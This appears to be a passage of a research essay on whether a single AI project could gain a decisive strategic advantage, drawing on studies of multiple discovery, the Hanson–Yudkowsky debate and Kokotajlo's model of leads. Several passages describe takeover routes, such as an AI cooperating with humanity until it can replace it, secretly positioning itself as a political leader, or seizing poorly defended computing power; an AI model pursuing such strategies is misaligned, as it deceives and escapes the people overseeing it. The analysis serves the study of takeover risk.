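The First World War split international science in two. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, conferences with speakers from both sides largely stopped, and the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger translated the titles of scientific papers into English and compared each paper with the most similar ones from its own side and from the enemy's. Before 1914, an American paper resembled its closest German counterparts about as much as its closest American ones. During the war, papers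 from the two sides became less similar each year. The decline stopped afterwards, but the similarity did not fully recover.

If the two sides had been making the same discoveries in parallel, their titles should have stayed similar. However, titles show only what people were working on, and governments at war may have given their scientists different problems. We also cannot tell from the comparison whether each side would eventually have reached the other's results.

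The Cold War lasted much longer, and Soviet mathematicians were strong in some areas that Americans worked on less. The Soviet mathematician whose colleagues could help Diaconis with a 20-year-old problem was one example. Andrey Kolmogorov developed important results in probability from the 1930s onwards and trained a school of gifted students in Moscow. One of them, Vladimir Arnold, solved a famous problem that David Hilbert had posed and went on to found the field of symplectic topology. Borjas and Doran found that American mathematicians did far less work in these areas than the size of their community would suggest.

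Yet the total output of American mathematics and the citations it received changed little after the Soviet collapse. Clancy suggests that the most important Soviet ideas may already have reached the West, or that Americans may have found them independently. Some results were certainly found on both sides. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) lists Cook's theorem, a founding result in the theory of which problems computers can solve quickly, as a simultaneous discovery. Stephen Cook proved it in Toronto, and Leonid Levin reached it independently in Moscow at about the same time.

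Even so, the gaps that Borjas and Doran found count against premise 2. But much of this mathematics had no obvious practical use, so fewer people had a reason to look for it than for a new weapon or a better engine.

### Major inventions

Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) covers only inventions that changed history. Potter selected about 190 from between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. For each, he looked for anyone else who had described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, seriously tried to build it, or succeeded or nearly succeeded.

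The transistor counts as a multiple discovery because Julius Lilienfeld patented a similar idea in 1926, more than 20 years before Bell Labs applied for its patent, though almost certainly no one could have built his device with the materials of the time. The Haber–Bosch process for making ammonia counts because Wilhelm Ostwald had also tried high pressure and metal catalysts, without success. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain, by contrast, both built working jet engines.

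Potter found that more than one person or group had worked on 105 of the inventions (55%), and that more than one had succeeded or nearly succeeded with 72 (38%). Seven people in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. The rate did not vary much between mechanical, chemical, electrical and medical inventions, or between 1800 and 1970, although multiple successes may have become less common in the twentieth century.

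These shares are much higher than Clancy's but lower than some writers claim. The law professor Mark Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show that two or more teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. But Potter found no second effort of any kind for about 85 of his 190 cases.

The 72 successes and near-successes matter more for premise 2 than the 105 efforts, because a rival needs something that works. Even 72 may be too high a count, since a near-success might need years of further work and Potter did not require the efforts to fall within any particular period.

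Potter also defined inventions broadly. For example, he counted both Charles Parsons and Gustaf de Laval as inventors of the steam turbine, although their turbines were of different types. A patent examiner might treat these as two inventions, but the broad definition is better suited to questions about power, because a rival whose turbine drives a warship equally well has caught up even if its design is different.

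### Importance and visibility

The gap between 3% and 38% probably exists mainly because important problems attract more people. Lamps caused fires in mines, steel rusted, and gunpowder smoke hid the battlefield, so many inventors worked on safety lamps, stainless steel and smokeless powder. They also had the same materials and techniques, which led them to similar solutions.

Protein research provides the cleanest evidence. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations a paper on each protein would receive, using only facts available before the work began, such as how many people had already written about the protein and whether it occurs in humans. Proteins with more predicted citations attracted more teams. In their main sample, the most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on structures with several discoverers received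 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest.

The other studies suggest the same thing. In Hagstrom's survey, scientists with more citations were more likely to have lost a race, even after allowing for how many papers they had written. More valuable patents are also more likely to block a later application.

Hill and Stein's predictions used only information available in advance, so they measure how important a discovery looked before anyone made it. Clancy concludes that people are most likely to miss ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few are looking for them. This fits Lemley's observation that inventions with a single inventor often came from an accident or a failed experiment. Potter is less worried, because the rate of multiples on his list is high even though it includes discoveries, such as electrical induction, whose value emerged later.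 He calls this weak evidence because he did not calculate separate rates for inventions whose importance was recognised beforehand and those whose importance was not.

Premise 2 is about important discoveries in general, but the evidence supports it mainly for discoveries whose importance people could foresee. A project that solved a problem its whole field was working on would probably have rivals close behind, but one that gained its advantage from a neglected line of research or an accident might have none for decades.

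The two figures differ partly because the studies count different things. The 2.9% for proteins covers discoveries that overlapped before publication, while Potter's 38% includes efforts that may be many years apart. Over that time, a small yearly chance of duplication can add up to a large one.

### How long an idea can go unfound

Clancy shows how quickly it adds up. The rediscovery rate, p, is the yearly chance that another group independently finds an idea that one group has dropped or kept to itself. If p stays constant, the chance that nobody else has found the idea after n years is

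(1 − p)^n

If an idea has a 3% chance of being found each year, the chance that it is still unfound after 20 years is 0.97^20, or 54%. At 10% a year, that chance is 12%.

| Yearly rediscovery rate | Unfound after 2 years | Unfound after 5 years | Unfound after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 98% | 96% | 85% |
| 2% | 96% | 90% | 67% |
| 3% | 94% | 86% | 54% |
| 10% | 81% | 59% | 12% |

The 0.8% is Clancy's upper estimate for patents, and the 2% and 3% come from the studies of papers, assuming a project takes a year. If a project takes two years, the same studies imply that 74% to 82% of ideas would still be unfound after 20 years. The 10% is Clancy's illustration of what the rate might be for an important idea, and nobody has measured the actual rate.

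Clancy asked whether someone else would eventually have made a given discovery, and for important ideas the answer is usually yes. Premise 2 also requires rediscovery to be fast. Even at a rate of 10% a year, the chance of rediscovery takes more than six years to reach one half. The rate would have to be 50% a year for rivals to have an even chance within the one-year takeoff in Bostrom's example. However, the evidence on these rates all comes from human researchers, and the rate could be much higher if many groups had capable AI systems doing research.

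The formula also assumes that the rate never changes, but it might rise as researchers fill in the surrounding knowledge, or fall as the field moves on to other topics. The formula also applies the same rate to every idea, which makes rediscovery look more likely than it is. Suppose a quarter of ideas have a rate of 10% a year and the rest have a rate of 0.7%. The average is still about 3%, but 68% of the ideas would have no second discoverer after 20 years, instead of 54%. This is because other groups soon rediscover the popular ideas but take a very long time to reach most of the rest.

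### A model based on chance

Potter's figures cover only the inventions that somebody made. Estimating how many others everyone missed requires a model. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested one, and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested and developed it. Simonton's *Abstracts 1-199* summarise several papers on the subject.

Suppose that many people might make a given discovery, and each has a small, independent chance of doing so. The number who succeed then follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number of finders, λ (lambda). The chance that nobody makes the discovery is e^(−λ), and the chance that exactly one person does is λe^(−λ). Since history records only the discoveries that at least one person made, the share of recorded discoveries with more than one finder is

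1 − λ/(e^λ − 1)

Potter's share of 38% implies that λ is about 0.9. Out of 1,000 equally findable inventions, about 407 would then be missed altogether, 366 would have one finder, and 227 would have two or more. Those 227 are 38% of the 593 that somebody found.

A front-runner that makes an invention has the same 41% chance of being its only finder. If the front-runner is only one of many possible finders, leaving it out hardly changes λ, so the chance that nobody else finds the invention is still about e^(−0.9). The chance that another group also finds it is therefore 59%, well above the 38% of inventions that have several finders. The 59% is higher because it is calculated per finder, so an invention with three finders counts three times.

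A front-runner with ten such inventions would, on average, be the only finder of four of them. The other six might each have a different second finder. Merton similarly thought that other people would eventually have made all of a scientific genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken a considerable number of people to do so. The rest of the world together can match such a person even if no single rival does.

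Simonton found that the model accounts for almost all the variation in how many finders each multiple has in the lists of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas. It also implies that people missed more than a third of possible discoveries. He then compared chance with two older explanations, that discoveries depend on individual genius and that they come when the age is ready for them. An analysis of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors supported chance most, followed by the readiness of the age.

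The estimate of missed discoveries can be wrong even when the model fits the data well. The model assumes that every discovery has the same λ, and small departures from that assumption can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose a tenth of possible inventions have a λ of 2 and the rest have a λ of 0.1. About 37% of recorded inventions would then have more than one finder, almost the same as in Potter's data, but 83% of all possible inventions would have been missed.

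The model also assumes that finders do not affect one another. If people give up when they hear that someone else has succeeded, the record contains fewer multiples than it would if the first finder had kept quiet, and the true share of missed inventions is lower than 41%. Brannigan and Wanner proposed a version of the model that allows for this. Simonton fitted it to the lists and found a small effect in the opposite direction, with one finder making another slightly more likely. Differences in λ between discoveries would produce the same pattern.

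Finally, the model assumes that historians have recorded every finder. Simonton thinks they may have overlooked many multiples, particularly those with few finders, in which case λ is higher than estimates based on the record.

He later ran six simulations with different assumptions about communication, each attempt's chance of success, and whether discoveries could run out. All six produced the same distribution of finders per multiple discovery, but they gave different figures for how many discoveries nobody made. The 41% is therefore best treated as an illustration, because the historical record fits several very different answers.

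### Whether the finders were independent

Even when two people are credited with a discovery, it may be unclear whether they worked independently. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways of vulcanising rubber, but Hancock apparently began after obtaining a sample of Goodyear's rubber and working out how Goodyear had made it. Werner von Siemens may have got the idea for an electric tram from the Russian inventor Fyodor Pirotsky, though it seems certain only that Siemens had access to a publication about Pirotsky's work. Potter left out clear copies but generally trusted historians who called two efforts independent, and he kept some cases where one inventor may have known about the other. Some of his 72 multiple successes may therefore have involved imitation.

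People who have never met can also depend on the same sources. Merton argued that multiple discoveries happen because scientists far apart respond to the same accumulated knowledge and social needs. The high rate of multiple discovery for major inventions therefore partly reflects how openly people published. If a front-runner stopped publishing, its rivals would lose access to its discoveries and the steps leading up to them, and they might start to work on different things, as scientists did during the First World War.

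A rival that copies an invention ends the front-runner's lead just as one that reinvents it does, so for premise 2, whether a rival made the discovery independently matters mainly when the front-runner can prevent copying. AI companies often announce similar results within months of one another, but they also hire one another's staff and study one another's products. We therefore can't infer from their record how soon a rival would catch up with a project that kept its work secret.

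### Larger teams and fewer rivals

Premise 1 may also undermine premise 2. If a discovery needs a large team with the right mix of specialists, fewer groups will be able to repeat it.

Suppose that 1,000 innovators are spaced evenly around Jones's circle of knowledge and that an idea draws on 30% of the circle, so 300 of them specialise in something relevant. If each knows 10% of the circle, they can form 100 complete teams of three, but if each knows only 5%, they can form only 50 complete teams of six. In general, the number of complete teams is the number of innovators multiplied by the breadth of their expertise, b. Narrower expertise therefore means fewer possible rivals, unless the number of innovators grows fast enough to compensate. If the number of teams halved and each team's chance of success stayed the same, λ would fall from 0.9 to 0.45, and the share of inventions that everyone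 missed would rise from 41% to 64%.

The number of researchers has probably grown fast enough so far to offset increasing specialisation. Specialisation rose by only about 6% per decade in Jones's patent data, while the research workforce grew steeply. But new fields also opened up, which gave the additional researchers more problems to spread across. The rate of duplicate discovery has not obviously fallen. Hagstrom's survey implies about 2.5% per project in 1966, and Hill and Stein found 2.9% several decades later, but they studied different fields and used different methods. Potter found no clear trend, but his data stop in 1970, just before the patents Jones used to track inventors begin.

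Merton also worried that governments trying to avoid paying for the same work twice might fund only one team, or very few, on each problem. With so few people trying, he warned, a discovery "may become anything but inevitable".

High costs can have the same effect as cautious funders. Suppose only a few organisations can afford to work on a problem, and each has a 20% chance of solving it within a given period. An organisation that solves it has a 41% chance of being the only one to do so if it has four rivals, and an 80% chance if it has one. Larger teams would offset this only if their size made each team more likely to succeed.

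## The case that no project can out-innovate the rest of the world

Even a front-runner with few close rivals would probably need more than one or two discoveries that nobody else has, because the rest of the world is far larger and keeps inventing. According to Premise 3, a project must either out-innovate everyone else across many fields or keep a decisive discovery secret. The fullest defence of the first half comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008 and replied to Bostrom's book in 2014.

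### Hanson's argument against a local explosion

Hanson uses "local explosion" to mean that one machine, built by one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, goes within weeks from usually losing to a single human to being able to take over the world. He accepts that machines will eventually do almost every mental task better than people, and that this could greatly speed up economic growth. But he finds it implausible that the growth would be so uneven.

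Hanson sees intelligence as just the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many of them. Brains and computers both do these tasks by combining modules. A system that does well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, and a much better system needs much better versions of them. He thinks a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could not produce nearly that much innovation. Industry took thousands of inventions and spread over thousands of places, but someone in the year 1000 who had heard that it was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might have pictured one blacksmith creating it and threatening the town with it.

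People who expect an intelligence explosion often point out that someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others, as if all the tests drew on a single ability. Hanson replies that separate modules would produce the same pattern, because most tasks use many of them. Suppose there are 100 modules that vary independently from person to person, and each of two tests draws equally on 50, with 25 in common. Scores on the two tests would have a correlation of 0.5 without any general ability, so the pattern in test scores doesn't show whether one exists.

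Hanson is not persuaded by Bostrom's feedback loop, because better software helps everyone write better software. Suppose a project starts with a thousandth of the world's capacity to innovate. To match everyone else, it needs about ten more doublings than they get, since 2^10 is 1,024. If feedback lets the whole world double its capacity every month, the project doubles every month too and still has a thousandth of the total. It can catch up only if the feedback is much stronger inside the project than outside.

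A project could try to get ahead by keeping its improvements to itself. Hanson answers that isolation also cuts it off from the revenue it needs to grow. This argument was stronger when selling software usually meant handing over a copy. AI companies now sell access to models that run on their own computers, so they can earn money from an improvement without revealing how it works, although rivals can still study the models' answers. The companies can also use a new model in their own research before anyone else has it.

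Hanson makes one exception. If engineers learned to copy a human brain into a computer, the gain might be sudden, because a copy that almost works isn't very useful.

### Engelbart and the debate with Yudkowsky

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts from 2008. Hanson begins by imagining a company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that can be used to improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

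The closest real case Hanson knows is that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better tools for building tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software in advance would have helped much, because a tool also needs "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

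Yudkowsky's answer is that Engelbart's loop was too weak. In a comment on the debate, he says he focuses mostly on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, and on how much each success helps with the next. He thinks these explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. A better text editor saves a programmer some time but doesn't change the programmer's brain, while an AI that improves its own reasoning can use that better reasoning to make further improvements.

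Hanson agrees that some innovations had very unequal results. For example, today's form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth. Farming and industry spread more evenly, mainly, he thinks, because information leaked more easily between competitors. He therefore expects leaks and shared standards to keep AI developers close together. Yudkowsky accepted these as factors, so the two differ mostly over how much leaks would matter once an AI was improving itself. Engelbart's failure is only weak evidence on that question, because nothing in his laboratory could do research by itself.

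### Specialisation and trade

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall argues in *Engineering Utopia*, which *Disjunctive AI scenarios* summarises, that a self-improving AI might not try to do everything itself. He notes that while the AI is improving its software, the rest of the economy is improving its own, so the AI does better to concentrate on what it is best at and buy the rest.

Economists call this comparative advantage, and it applies even to an AI that is better than everyone at everything. Suppose the AI can write 100 programs or design 10 chips in a day, while an outside firm can write one program or design one chip. The AI gives up ten programs for each chip it designs, while the firm gives up only one. Both therefore gain if the AI trades the firm more than one program but fewer than ten for a chip design, even though the AI designs chips ten times as fast.

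Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, also doubts that a lone machine could improve itself indefinitely. Like Singer and Garzino Demo, he thinks an individual can get stuck on a wrong approach where a varied community would not. He concludes that self-improvement could continue without limit only once there is a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, and he expects this requirement to slow a takeoff.

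Both arguments are about the fastest way for an AI to grow, and neither shows that growth through trade is harmless. The AI researcher Vadim Kosoy, commenting on *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, thought an AI might cooperate with humanity only until it had prepared a better alternative. Similarly, a country can trade with its neighbours for years and then invade them. Still, an AI that depends on others for chips can't turn on its suppliers until it has replaced them, which gives people more time to notice what it is doing.

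Hall's community may not offer much protection either, because he also says anyone who can build a machine with human-level intelligence can build one that emulates the scientific community.

### Tools, companies and collective ability

The writer Magnus Vinding goes further than Hall and questions whether individual intelligence explains much of human power. In a passage that *Disjunctive AI scenarios* quotes, he compares a tribe of thirty humans with a tribe of thirty chimpanzees and observes that neither rules the Earth. He argues that humans came to dominate because millions of them could pass on and add to what earlier generations had learned, so an AI as capable as one human would be far less capable than human society.

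Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* applies the same thinking to self-improvement. Engineers already use the latest machines to design the next ones, and some of those machines do calculations that no human could. Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who offers Intel as an example of a superhuman intelligence that improves itself. Intel's faster chips let its engineers run better simulations, which help them design still faster chips. But Intel did not pull far ahead of the rest of the economy, and its growth slowed as it became larger. Naam found the same at Google, and concluded that negative feedback tends to slow positive feedback.

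The economist Glen Weyl has made a similar point more recently. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), he regards companies, governments and religions as already superintelligent, because they let large communities achieve what individuals could not. His example is Kaizen, a Japanese system of factory management. Nobody could teach every worker everything about making a car, so Kaizen gives workers selected information about the whole production process so they can improve their own part of it.

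Yudkowsky thinks groups are much less capable than their size suggests. In *New report*, a summary of his 2013 technical report on the intelligence explosion, he cites the chess match that Garry Kasparov won against "the World", a large group of people who voted on each move. If a group's ability grew only with the square root of its size, 10,000 people together would be only 100 times as able as one person, and a single mind that able could match them. But research is easier to divide among people than the choice of a chess move, which is why Jones's specialists can form useful teams. The match therefore probably understates what a scientific community can do.

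Intel's feedback loop also depended on human engineers, whose abilities did not double with each generation of chips. An AI that could do the engineers' work would remove this limit. Vinding doubts that engineers are the main limit, and predicts that with a million times as many of them, shortages of hardware and energy would soon limit progress instead. That objection doesn't depend on groups being cleverer than individuals, and it will still apply if AI does all the design work.

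His argument from culture is weaker against AI than against a lone human. A human who grew up alone would know almost nothing, but Kosoy pointed out that an AI would have humanity's accumulated knowledge available to it, or at least the part that people have written down.

### A simple core of intelligence

All these arguments assume that becoming much more capable takes a very large number of improvements. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2025 that it might take only a few, because there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet.

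Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. He believes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is mostly one learning algorithm repeated about 100 million times. The design has to fit into a fairly small genome, and evolution changed little of it after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. Yet the same brain invented farming, computers and rockets without further modification. Byrnes takes this to mean that a researcher who understood the algorithm would not need to build a separate module for each of these tasks.

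He thinks that after the discovery, training a system as able as a human might need only one consumer graphics card. Once the new kind of AI was doing anything that looked impressive, another 0 to 30 person-years of research might take it far beyond human ability. By his estimate, the same progress takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast. The whole change could take two years at most, and might happen within one training run. Most of the world would not be working on the new method, so its much larger research effort would not help it keep up.

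If such a simple method exists, somebody should arguably have found it already, given how much money it would make. Byrnes answered that people sometimes take a long time to discover useful ideas, such as putting wheels on suitcases. He also suggested that the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had remained unproved despite a million-dollar prize, might turn out to have a simple proof.

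One critic replied that a weak version of the new method would come first and developers would combine it with existing models, so progress would be more gradual. Evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm should also have useful partial versions. But engineers may not find the parts in the order evolution did. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place, even though its inventors started with cruder engines that worked.

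The comparison with chimpanzees does not clearly favour Byrnes. Hall also argues that humans must have some general learning ability that other animals lack, because the difference in results is so great. He notes that Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than ours but barely changed their technology in 100,000 years. Hanson explains the human advantage differently in *The Age of Em* (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). He says that human and primate brains differ only modestly, but that culture began to accumulate once humans could copy one another well enough. Under either explanation, a small change in the brain could have had enormous effects. But an AI that already had access to human culture might gain little from crossing the same threshold.

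### Many small improvements or a few large ones

Hanson lists "lumpy design" among the things that make competitors unequal, meaning that quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. Suppose progress depends on 1,000 small improvements, and each competitor has an even chance of finding each one. Nearly every competitor will find between 450 and 550, and the best of ten will typically be about 5% ahead of the average. If progress depends on four large improvements instead, one competitor in sixteen will find all four and one in sixteen will find none.

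This calculation assumes that every competitor has the same chance of finding each small improvement. If one has a 90% chance and the others have 50%, it will find about 900 of 1,000 improvements, while each of the others finds about 500. A large number of small improvements keeps competitors close to one another only if none of them becomes much better at finding improvements. Yudkowsky expects a self-improving AI to become much better at this, so Hanson has to argue that the skill is made up of many small skills. He does say that a project would have to become better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning, and that general theories of innovation are unlikely to help much.

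Large language models are hard to reconcile with that claim. One general method, training a model to predict text and then training it further, has produced systems that can translate, write programs and answer legal questions without a separately built module for each task. Hanson also wrote in 2014 that software might take centuries to rival human abilities, and that in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen a choice of architecture make a huge difference. Language models now rely on the transformer, an architecture from 2017. By 2020, tests had shown that transformers improved more than an older design as computing power increased. Hall made a similar error when he predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers.

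Other evidence favours Hanson. He argued that progress in software depends mostly on hardware getting cheaper, and language models improved a great deal because companies trained them with far more computing power. Byrnes's critic observed that the core of a modern language model would fit into a guide of about 30 pages, but that developing it into today's systems took many years of research. Some skills also have to be developed separately. For example, to make a model good at running a restaurant, developers might collect emails and files from successful restaurants or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in.

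The transformer also shows that a large improvement does not always give its inventors a large lead. Google researchers published it, and companies around the world built on it. An innovation can be "lumpy" and still leave competitors close together if information about it leaks or its inventors give it away.

Byrnes replies that none of this bears much on his scenario, because he thinks language models will never reach superintelligence. He expected them to remain everyday research aids, like search engines, but they have already gone further. By November 2026 Claude, Anthropic's language model, was doing most or all of the work in over a quarter of the steps needed to develop its next version. The better language models become at research, the less reason there is to think superintelligence must wait for a different method. And if it comes from language models, it will come from an industry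 of very large companies with similar methods, which fits premise 3 much better than a small group with a secret would.

It also means the front-runner would not start from a tiny share of the world's resources. Christiano has remarked that the debate was once about a handful of people taking over the world, but is now about whether a $10 trillion company could grow explosively to $300 trillion. He thought the original scenario looked even less likely than before. But the company would need just under five doublings to grow that much, while a project with a thousandth of the world's capacity would need ten to catch up.

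Some of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "intelligence". EA Global's *Reframing superintelligence* (2018), a talk by the researcher Eric Drexler, separates the ability to learn from the ability to perform. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for doing something well. Hanson's thousands of modules plausibly describe what an expert has, while Byrnes describes a very fast learner. He says his superintelligence might know nothing about cryptocurrency at first, and would need perhaps a day to reach an expert's level. A few large improvements could produce such a learner, but it would still have to acquire thousands of skills. How much that protects the rest of the world depends on how many of those skills can be learned by reading and thinking alone.

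### Whether one decisive field is enough

Premise 3 would fail if a project could dominate the world through one field, even if Hanson were right about broad competence. The first atomic bombs required advances in physics, chemistry and engineering, but none in farming or medicine.

A project needs a much smaller productivity advantage to match the rest of the world in one field than in all of them. Suppose it does a thousandth of the world's research, all of it in a field that receives a hundredth of everyone else's. It would have to be about ten times as productive per unit of effort to match the others in that field, and about a thousand times as productive to match them in all research. If the others noticed and moved enough researchers to raise the field's share to a tenth, the project would need to be about a hundred times as productive. Surprise therefore matters a great deal, and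 it is hardest to achieve in fields such as weapons research, where governments already watch one another.

It is also unclear which field would be decisive. Vinding doubts that mathematical genius is among the cognitive abilities most relevant to taking over the world. John von Neumann was among the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century, but he was not an obvious candidate to do so. A new weapon would be decisive only if it worked against every serious opponent and its owner could produce enough of it and survive any retaliation. Many inventions would give a project a large lead in one area without meeting these conditions.

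One of the researchers Vinding was answering thought that a takeover would become easier as technology advanced, because better tools increase the effect of any difference in ability. Vinding replied that other people would have the better tools too, and that the AI would have more technology to master. Which effect is larger probably varies by field. A more advanced economy has better defences, but it also has more machines that an intruder could control remotely.

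### Taking over what others have built

An agent can also gain power without producing much. Vinding suggests that anyone looking for a brain suited to taking over the world should examine Vladimir Putin's or Donald Trump's instead of von Neumann's. He means this as a criticism of the idea that intelligence leads to power, but it also undermines premise 3. Both men gained control of institutions that millions of people had built and continued to run, without out-innovating their countries.

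Kosoy argued that because power is spread very unevenly among people, an AI with enough charisma and political skill could join human society, become a political or even a religious leader, and secretly prepare to do without humans. If Vinding is right that human power comes from cooperation, whoever directs the cooperation has the power, even if they contribute little to it.

Politics has its own obstacles. Leaders depend on officials, soldiers and voters who may stop obeying, and even the most powerful leader rules only one country. Rival politicians would have AI advisers as well. An AI that wanted to rule everywhere would have to win over many separate institutions, some of which exist to prevent anyone from gaining too much power. This seems likely to take longer than the few weeks that Hanson was arguing against, but premise 3 sets no time limit.

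An AI could gain an advantage faster by theft than by innovation. In the passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Hanson says the AI would have to surpass the rest of the world at some combination of "theft or innovation", so his version of the premise is broader than the usual one. Yudkowsky made the same point about computers in 2008. Many people can use a good design at once, but an AI that takes over poorly defended computing power can keep other AIs out of it. If a project with a thousandth of the world's computing power seized a tenth of it, its share would rise a hundredfold, or nearly seven doublings, without any improvement to its software.

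Hanson replies that the whole world, including other AIs, would be working to protect itself. That makes theft harder, but the size of the world economy doesn't show that this protection would succeed. Although a larger economy does more research and is therefore harder to out-innovate, it also contains more computers, money and factories to steal. Premise 3 therefore also needs the claim that the rest of the world can defend what it has built.

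## How long a lead lasts

A project that can't out-innovate the rest of the world might still get ahead by using everyone else's discoveries while keeping its own secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in a 2019 article for AI Impacts that this could happen even in a gradual takeoff. He then found a serious mistake in his argument, and his correction helps explain what determines how long a lead lasts.

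### Thirty years in three

Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's forecast that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects making progress at once. Even so, he gave at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Kokotajlo's evidence comes from imagining wars between countries from different periods. He compared their strength using chess's Elo ratings, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have been about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. He also noted that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and that newer ships soon made those steamships obsolete. He concluded that at several points in the past 300 years, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the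 world. If progress is 10 times faster, three years bring as much change as 30 did then. If it is 100 times faster, less than four months is enough.

The naval examples can also support the opposite conclusion. One reader remarked that a better ship design gave a navy little lasting advantage, because every country with enough shipyards adopted it and the arms race began again. Another noted that Kokotajlo's examples are countries, while his AI projects are mostly companies. A company with a 30-year lead would have no army, and the rest of its country would not share that lead.

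### Shared and hoarded ideas

Nobody got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution, so Kokotajlo had to explain how an AI project could gain an equivalent lead. In his model, each project finds ideas at its own rate and either publishes them or keeps them secret. Each project can use its own secret ideas and all published ideas.

Suppose ten projects each find 100 ideas a year, and nine of them publish everything. After a year, each of the nine can use 900 ideas. The tenth, which publishes nothing, can use 1,000, so it is ahead of the others even though it found only a tenth of the ideas.

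This is a problem for premise 3, which allows a project only two routes to power. The secretive project hasn't out-innovated the rest of the world, and it doesn't need any single secret to be decisive. If having more ideas also helps it find new ones, its lead in ideas will keep growing.

Such a project must prevent leaks and pay its bills. England tried to keep its early industrial technology to itself, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise. Kokotajlo thought that an AI project would leak less than a whole economy and would need to keep its secrets for only a few years. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

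DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year when Kokotajlo wrote, and its parent company kept funding it. Christiano objected, as Hanson had, that a project that sells nothing lacks the revenue to keep up. In a very fast-growing economy, investors who could afford to fund a leading project one year might be relatively poor three years later. A government could avoid this problem by taxing the growing economy and spending the money on its own secret project. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead and win a war, but he doubted that a company could.

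Rivals could also form a coalition and share their research only with one another. Kokotajlo expected large coalitions to fail because a single company can keep secrets much more easily than a large group can. A small coalition might keep its research secret, but it would then in effect be another project that could gain a decisive advantage.

### Lead in ideas and lead in time

Kokotajlo mistakenly treated a lead in ideas as a lead in time. A *lead in ideas* is the number of useful ideas the front-runner has that a rival lacks, while a *lead in time* is how long the rival needs to reach the front-runner's present position. He uses his model to explain how a lead in ideas can grow, but his historical argument requires a lead in time.

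He compared the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is what happens if every project keeps all its ideas secret. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from published work, it is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks a lot.

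Suppose, for illustration, that countries in the industrial era found 10 ideas a year, so a 30-year lead was worth 300 ideas. A project three years ahead at that pace has 30 secret ideas. If everyone then speeds up tenfold, a rival can find 30 ideas in 0.3 years. Kokotajlo had assumed that the project would still be three years ahead, but at the new pace a three-year lead takes 300 ideas, ten times as many secrets as the project started with. He concluded that accumulating that many is almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

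One reader asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas after all, and Kokotajlo thought it might. It does in the example, because the project needs 300 ideas whatever the pace. But the original argument still fails, because the project has only 30.

He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be decisive and that leads of this length are fairly common. He also thought one company might be doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, and that this share would probably be enough to gain a decisive advantage.

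A simple model supports his emphasis on the company's share. Suppose a company finds a share s of the world's new ideas and keeps them all, while everyone else publishes. If nothing leaks, nobody rediscovers anything, and the pace stays steady, its lead after T years is

lead in time = s × T / (1 − s)

After three years, the company is 1.3 years ahead if it has 30% of the research and 11 days ahead if it has 1%. By Kokotajlo's standard, a lead of 1.3 years would be decisive if progress were at least 23 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a speed within the range he assumed. If the pace kept rising, the others would catch up sooner. A company with 30% of the relevant research is very different from the tiny project that Hanson argued against.

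### How secrecy sets the length of a lead

That model leaves out leaks and rediscovery. The following illustration, which also uses invented numbers, includes them.

A front-runner adds 40 secret ideas a year to its stock and loses ideas to rediscovery and leaks at a rate of half the stock a year. The stock settles at 80, where it loses 40 ideas a year and gains 40. A rival that finds 50 ideas a year would need 1.6 years to find 80, so the front-runner is 1.6 years ahead. In general, once the stock has settled,

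lead in time = (front-runner's secret ideas per year / rival's ideas per year) × average time an idea stays secret

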